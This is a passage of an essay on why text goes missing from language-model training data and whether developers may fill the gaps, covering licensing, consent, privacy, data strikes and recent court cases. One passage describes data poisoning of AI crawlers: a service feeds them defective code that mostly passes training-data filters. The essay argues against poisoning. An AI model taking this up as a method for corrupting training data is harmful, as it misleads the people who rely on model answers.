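Rewriting is useful when a source exists but the model has trouble learning from it. In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues took 265 stories and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about the people and things in them. Training on that text raised a small model's score on questions about the originals from 39% to 56%. Training on the originals alone did not help. If the harmonium forum gave a developer one post about an unusual glue, the developer could use this method to help a model remember it. The model would also repeat any mistakes the rewriting model made.

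Rewriting can also recover pages that a filter has rejected. Thao Nguyen and colleagues had a model rewrite discarded web pages, then mixed the results with text that had passed the filter. They reported in 2025 that this mixture raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.5 points.

### Which approach fits which absence

The table assumes that the community or publisher agrees, except in the row for retrieval.

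| Approach | Unsupported protocol | Login | Published refusal | Paywall | Filter after collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Rarely, as no one can sell for the network | Only if the host has the right to sell members' posts | Yes, if one owner holds the rights | Yes | Not needed |
| Payment per crawl | No | No | Yes, if the crawler's operator pays | Yes, if the publisher serves the full text | No |
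| Library scans and open scholarship | No | No | Only older or openly licensed versions | Older works and openly licensed papers | No |
| New text from a community | Yes, in small amounts | Yes, in small amounts | Yes, in small amounts | Rarely | Rarely |
| Separately trained module | Yes, given enough text and skill | Yes, but it may leak private text | Yes | Yes | Yes, and users can switch it off |
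| Retrieval | Only through a web proxy | Only if a user supplies the text | Often, even when the owner objects | Usually only the free part | Yes |
| Synthetic text | No | No | No | No | Yes, by rewriting rejected pages |

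## Should the gaps be filled?

A text may be missing from a model's training data because its writers are hiding, because its owner wants payment, or because its server couldn't handle the crawler traffic. People who argue about filling the gaps often assume only one of these reasons, and their arguments can fail when the reason is different.

### The people who ask

Some of the people harmed by a gap had no part in creating it. Suppose someone with a rare illness asks a chatbot about a side effect, and the only patients who have dealt with it write in a closed forum. The chatbot has to rely on leaflets and general medical sites, and it may guess, so the person who asked gets a worse answer.

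The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a deeper harm in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), arguing that people are wronged when their society has no shared concept for what is happening to them. One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s to escape a professor's unwanted advances. The term "sexual harassment" did not exist yet. Wood cited personal reasons for leaving and was refused unemployment benefit. Women came up with the term after comparing their experiences in a group. If such groups now meet on private servers, the terms they come up with may never reach the models that other people consult about similar experiences.

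But Wood's story also shows why groups need privacy. The women could speak freely because outsiders weren't listening, and they chose when to make the term public. A crawler that recorded such meetings would discourage people from holding them. The harm to people who ask is therefore a strong reason to help groups publish what they have learned, but a much weaker one to collect their discussions.

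### Public text and its readers

Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told The Atlantic in 2025 that robots should be as free to read as people are, and that anyone who objects shouldn't have put the text on the internet. On this view, a site owner who lets any stranger read a page has no good reason to block a stranger's program from reading it.

OpenAI makes a legal version of the argument. In American law, whether copying is fair use depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works and do not reproduce them, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. Some authors also defend fair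 use. Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) explains that the Authors Alliance wants to keep it strong because writers also build on earlier works.

The news publishers suing OpenAI reply that putting an article online doesn't give anyone an implied licence to train on it (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). Scale also matters, because a model trained on the harmonium forum can answer thousands of people's questions in the forum's place, while a person who reads it doesn't. And OpenAI's count of verbatim outputs doesn't address the concern of people who object to the purpose, since they would object even if the model never repeated a sentence.

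The two sides also disagree about whether developers could ask permission. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says that robust licensing markets for training already exist. Both are partly right, because developers can sign a contract with a company like News Corp but cannot negotiate with every person who ever posted on a forum.

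Another argument for filling the gaps is that when careful publishers refuse AI crawlers, careless ones supply a larger share of the text. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites refuse these crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. However, a duty to supply text for this reason would fall hardest on the newspapers that spend the most on accuracy, and developers can instead pay those newspapers or filter out the misinformation. The argument is strongest on subjects with very few careful sources. It hardly applies to the harmonium forum, which has no misinformation sites to compete with.

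### Consent and context

In 2024 Daniel van Strien, a librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of a million public posts from the social network Bluesky. Users were angry that nobody had asked their permission, and van Strien removed the dataset and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent". *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that the collection broke the community's norms even if it broke no law, and calls for a law to make opt-outs binding. It adds that such a law wouldn't stifle innovation, because many authors do consent. Fan and colleagues' experiments support this last claim for models' general ability, but not for their knowledge of rare facts.

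A consent rule has to distinguish between uses, because requiring consent for every use would also stop work that most people value. Historians quote letters without asking the writers' descendants, and linguists count words in newspapers without asking the reporters. Van Strien's dataset was meant partly for research on content moderation, which might have helped Bluesky's users.

Contextual integrity, the theory behind Hwang and colleagues' interviews, offers a way to do this. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it, describes any movement of information by five features. For a patient's post about a side effect, they might change like this:

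| Feature | In the forum | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | The patient | The patient |
| Who passes it on | The patient | A company |
| Who receives it | Other patients | Anyone who asks a chatbot |
| What kind of information it is | Personal experience of an illness | The same, or a general statement based on it |
| On what terms it passes | Mutual support | Whatever terms the company sets |

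A change in any of these can break the norms under which the patient wrote.

For Nissenbaum, though, breaking a norm can be justified if the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Sending reports of a dangerous side effect to a drug regulator might meet this test, because patients join the forum to stay well. A developer could make a similar case for training. The theory provides questions to ask, but people can still disagree about what a forum is for, as Hwang and colleagues' interviewees did about the fediverse.

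### Refusal as a considered decision

Some Indigenous scholars reject the assumption that missing knowledge is a problem for outsiders to solve. Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist, wrote in "On Ethnographic Refusal" (2007) about deciding what not to publish from research among the Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke, because outsiders could use it against the community. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in "R-Words: Refusing Research" (2014) that there is some knowledge universities don't deserve. In their view, refusal also turns attention to the institution that wants the knowledge and what it would do with it.

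If we apply this to language models, Te Hiku's decision to keep its recordings from outside companies doesn't need a technical remedy. A developer who looks for another way to get the recordings is ignoring that decision.

A model can still discuss a community that refuses to have its material crawled. If an anthropologist's notes from 1910 are online and the community's own account is not, the model will probably repeat the anthropologist's. Members may also disagree about what to keep private. These are good reasons for a community to consider publishing a correction, but they don't give a developer the right to decide for it.

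Other people refuse because exposure would put them in danger. A stalker might find them, or their family might learn a secret. The harm can be severe, and deleting the post afterwards won't reverse it. Including their posts usually makes somebody else's answer only slightly better. Training can expose people too, though less directly than search and retrieval do, so these posts need protection from all three.

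### Withholding text as bargaining power

Withholding text can also be a way to negotiate. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen used film ratings to simulate data strikes, in which users withhold data from a recommendation service to make it work worse. They concluded that strikes could be effective. In a 2021 paper, Vincent and Hecht simulated users giving their data to a small competitor instead. In some cases, data from 20% of users let the competitor reach 80% of the larger company's best performance.

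That result is encouraging for the competitor but less so for strikers. If a fifth of the data gives 80% of the performance, a strike by the other four fifths would lower the company's performance by only about 20%. Language models seem similarly robust in general use, since Fan and colleagues' scores changed little.

Strikers have more power over a narrow subject, where developers can't replace the missing text, but only if developers want that text. The harmonium forum may be the only source of some facts, yet hardly any chatbot users will ever ask about them. News Corp got a contract because many people want current news, while OpenAI turned down Mumsnet's six billion words. Small communities would probably have to act together, as the publishers in the Internet Licensing Collective do. In the meantime, some of the harm from the strike falls on the people who ask chatbots questions.

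Some opponents of AI do more than withhold their data. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mostly by altering images so that models would misread them. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning, which means deliberately feeding a model false or damaging material.

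The poisoning service Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code that look normal but contain errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also found 564 documents from poisoning services and crawler traps in Common Crawl.

The case for data strikes doesn't justify data poisoning. A well-tuned model can answer "I don't know" if the harmonium forum withholds its advice, but if the forum plants advice to use the wrong glue, someone with no part in the dispute may ruin an instrument.

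### What the law settles

Under EU law, rightholders can opt out of text and data mining by commercial developers, but not by research organisations, which have a separate exception.

A German case may settle what counts as a proper refusal. The nonprofit LAION published a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. One of the images was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION had downloaded from an agency whose website prohibited scraping (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*). In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled that LAION could rely on the research exception, and that the agency's ban was invalid because it wasn't machine-readable (Preiss, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates*, 2025). Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which is due to rule on 17 December 2026 (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). If that court rules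 only on the research exception, site owners still won't know whether a sentence in their terms of service can bind a commercial developer.

Even a robots.txt file may not be enough if it excludes only certain AI crawlers. Lawenda cites a 2024 ruling in which an Amsterdam court found such a file insufficient. The harmonium forum's original file named only CCBot and GPTBot, so it might be found insufficient too.

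American law has no equivalent opt-out, so developers there rely on fair use. Two district courts accepted that defence in 2025 for training on books, in the cases against Anthropic and Meta. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training, and it decided against the developer. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the case. A startup called ROSS had used 2,243 summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a search tool meant to replace Westlaw. ROSS's customers never saw the summaries, but the court held that this made little difference because both companies used them to help people find relevant law. The judges also observed that "ease is not a justification for copying", since ROSS could have written its training questions from the court opinions, which are free.

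The ruling suggests that developers take a greater legal risk when they use a source's work to build a direct substitute for it. It doesn't decide whether companies may train chatbots on public text. ROSS's tool found passages in existing opinions and wrote nothing itself, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case.

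Sidney Stein, a judge in New York, has to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use, in a case that combines lawsuits by authors and newspapers. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*).

Whatever Stein decides, copyright covers only some of the reasons for refusing. It protects an author's wording but not the facts, so the harmonium forum can't use it to stop a model from repeating which glue works. It also generally belongs to individual authors and eventually expires, so it is poorly suited to protecting what a whole people considers private.

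### Between taking everything and leaving the gap

One compromise is to fill gaps only by invitation, as the Aya project did when it asked volunteers to write new text. This respects consent, but the people who accept may differ from those who don't. A developer that relied on invitations alone would still have biased coverage, with the most wary communities missing.

Another option is to let chatbots fetch a community's pages and credit them, but not train on them. The community keeps control of its text, though the credit may bring its site few visitors.

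Recent legal opinion tends instead to favour training over retrieval. The Wikimedia Foundation told the New York court in October 2026 that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports a similar view from Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court. He considers training mostly lawful, but thinks answers from Google's Gemini can infringe press publishers' rights. The court doesn't have to follow his advice. These opinions are about copying, and a publisher can lose a reader when a chatbot reproduces its article. A hobbyist who wants to keep control of a page may still prefer retrieval to training.

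A developer can also leave the gap and train the model to respond that it lacks the information. This takes nothing from the community and spares users a confident mistake. But models can't always detect a gap, and users still need help when they get no answer. The response would be more useful if it also named the community's forum, provided its members wanted visitors.

### A support forum for a stigmatised condition

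The reasons for leaving text out are strongest when the people who wrote it are hiding. In 2010 PatientsLikeMe, a site where patients discuss their illnesses, caught a new member using software to copy messages from its private forum on mood disorders. The account belonged to the research company Nielsen. PatientsLikeMe itself sold its members' data to drug companies after removing the members' names.

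Removing names often isn't enough. Suppose a member mentions in separate posts that they live in a town of 20,000 people, are 43 years old, work as a nurse and have twins. If one resident in 80 is that age, one in 50 is a nurse and one in 100 has twins, and these traits are unrelated, the number of residents we would expect to match by chance is

20,000 × 1/80 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.05

Anyone in the town who matches the personal details in a forum user's posts very likely wrote them. A chatbot with access to the forum could collect those details from years of posts much faster than a curious neighbour could.

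Other people with the same condition, including those too frightened to join, have the best claim to the forum's knowledge. They need the advice but not the members' life stories. If 40 members tried taking a drug in the morning and 31 slept better, the forum could publish those two numbers without exposing anyone. It could also publish a guide that members had written and checked for publication. Developers should leave the posts out of both training and retrieval unless their writers agree.

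### A medical publisher

A medical publisher that refuses crawlers usually wants to be paid, so the dispute is mostly about money. The harm from refusal is also easier to see than in most cases, because people act on medical answers and medicine was the only subject on which Fan and colleagues found a consistent gain when they returned withheld sites to a model's training data.

The publisher can argue that subscriptions pay for editing and for checking submissions, and that a developer with billions in revenue can afford a licence. Critics can reply that taxpayers often funded the research and that the scientists who reviewed it usually worked for free. This reply supports open publication more than unlicensed crawling, because an open licence would help patients, doctors and every developer, while one company's private copy would mainly help that company and its customers.

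Small developers and universities may not be able to afford paid licences, so the best medical knowledge could end up only in the most expensive models.

Partial access can also mislead, because abstracts tend to make treatments look better than the full papers do. The full papers are worth paying for, and until a developer has them, its model should be cautious about conclusions that appear in its training data only as summaries.

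The ROSS decision may matter if the publisher also sells summaries that help doctors choose treatments. A developer that trained a rival medical assistant on those summaries would be doing something close to what ROSS did. The comparison is weaker for a general chatbot that learned a clinical trial's result from a journal article.

### The fediverse's technical proposals

Software developers on the fediverse publish proposals for how their programs should work together. Evan Prodromou gave ChatGPT a paragraph from a proposal he had written and asked for the proposal's title, publisher, date and address, but ChatGPT failed to answer correctly. He then noticed that Codeberg, the nonprofit that hosts the proposals, blocked ChatGPT in its robots.txt.

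Prodromou roughly estimated that 10% of people use language models as their main search engine and half use them for some searches. Prodromou argued that these people don't switch to another search engine when a document is missing because "they don't even know they're missing your info". The hidden documents include FEP-5feb, the proposal that lets fediverse users keep their own posts out of search.

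Prodromou at first suspected that Codeberg's block on AI crawlers was a principled stand against language models. Another participant explained that the crawlers had made so many requests that Codeberg's main service was often very slow. Prodromou still called the block "really self-destructive". Someone else doubted that the block had caused ChatGPT's failure, since language models are bad at identifying where a paragraph came from even when they have seen it. One failed test can't show whether the block was responsible. The same person asked why anyone would encourage the misuse of a technology that was overloading public servers. Prodromou replied that getting information to the people who use language models mattered more than persuading them to stop.

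None of the reasons for leaving text out applies to the proposals themselves. They contain no personal secrets, nobody sells them, and their authors want as many programmers as possible to read them. But Codeberg has a good reason to protect its server. Prodromou therefore set up a copy of the proposals at another address, where chatbots can read them without sending more traffic to Codeberg.

### Who can agree for a group?

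Codeberg's block covers every project it hosts, including those whose authors would welcome chatbots. Commercial platforms also make such decisions for their customers, and one company's default setting accounts for most of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech and Slovak lists.

Lawenda describes three ways to design such a setting. A platform can opt everyone out and tell them how to opt back in, which protects the most sites. It can ask each owner at sign-up, which gives the best evidence of an informed choice. Or it can set no default and leave the decision to owners, most of whom will never make it.

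When a platform has to choose a default, refusal is usually easier to undo. An owner who later changes their mind can open the site to the next crawl, but text can't be taken back out of a trained model. However, Lawenda points out that a few platforms' defaults can change how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training, and losing text does the most harm to languages that have less of it online.

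The site owner often didn't write the text either. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court treated the agency's refusal as the photographer's own, because the agency acted under a contract with him. A forum's moderators rarely have such a contract with members, but they can still reasonably refuse for them, since a member who disagrees can usually publish the same advice elsewhere. Agreeing for members is harder to justify, because a member who objects can't undo it.

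Some groups have their own ways of deciding. Warumungu custom, for example, determines who may see a recording, and a company that wants one can ask the people with authority over it. A patients' forum has only moderators, who may have volunteered years ago to delete spam and have little mandate to decide for the members. A vote would give them a better one, but even a large majority shouldn't be able to expose the members who voted no. For impersonal text, such as advice on bellows, a majority decision seems fair as long as anyone who objects can have their own posts removed first.
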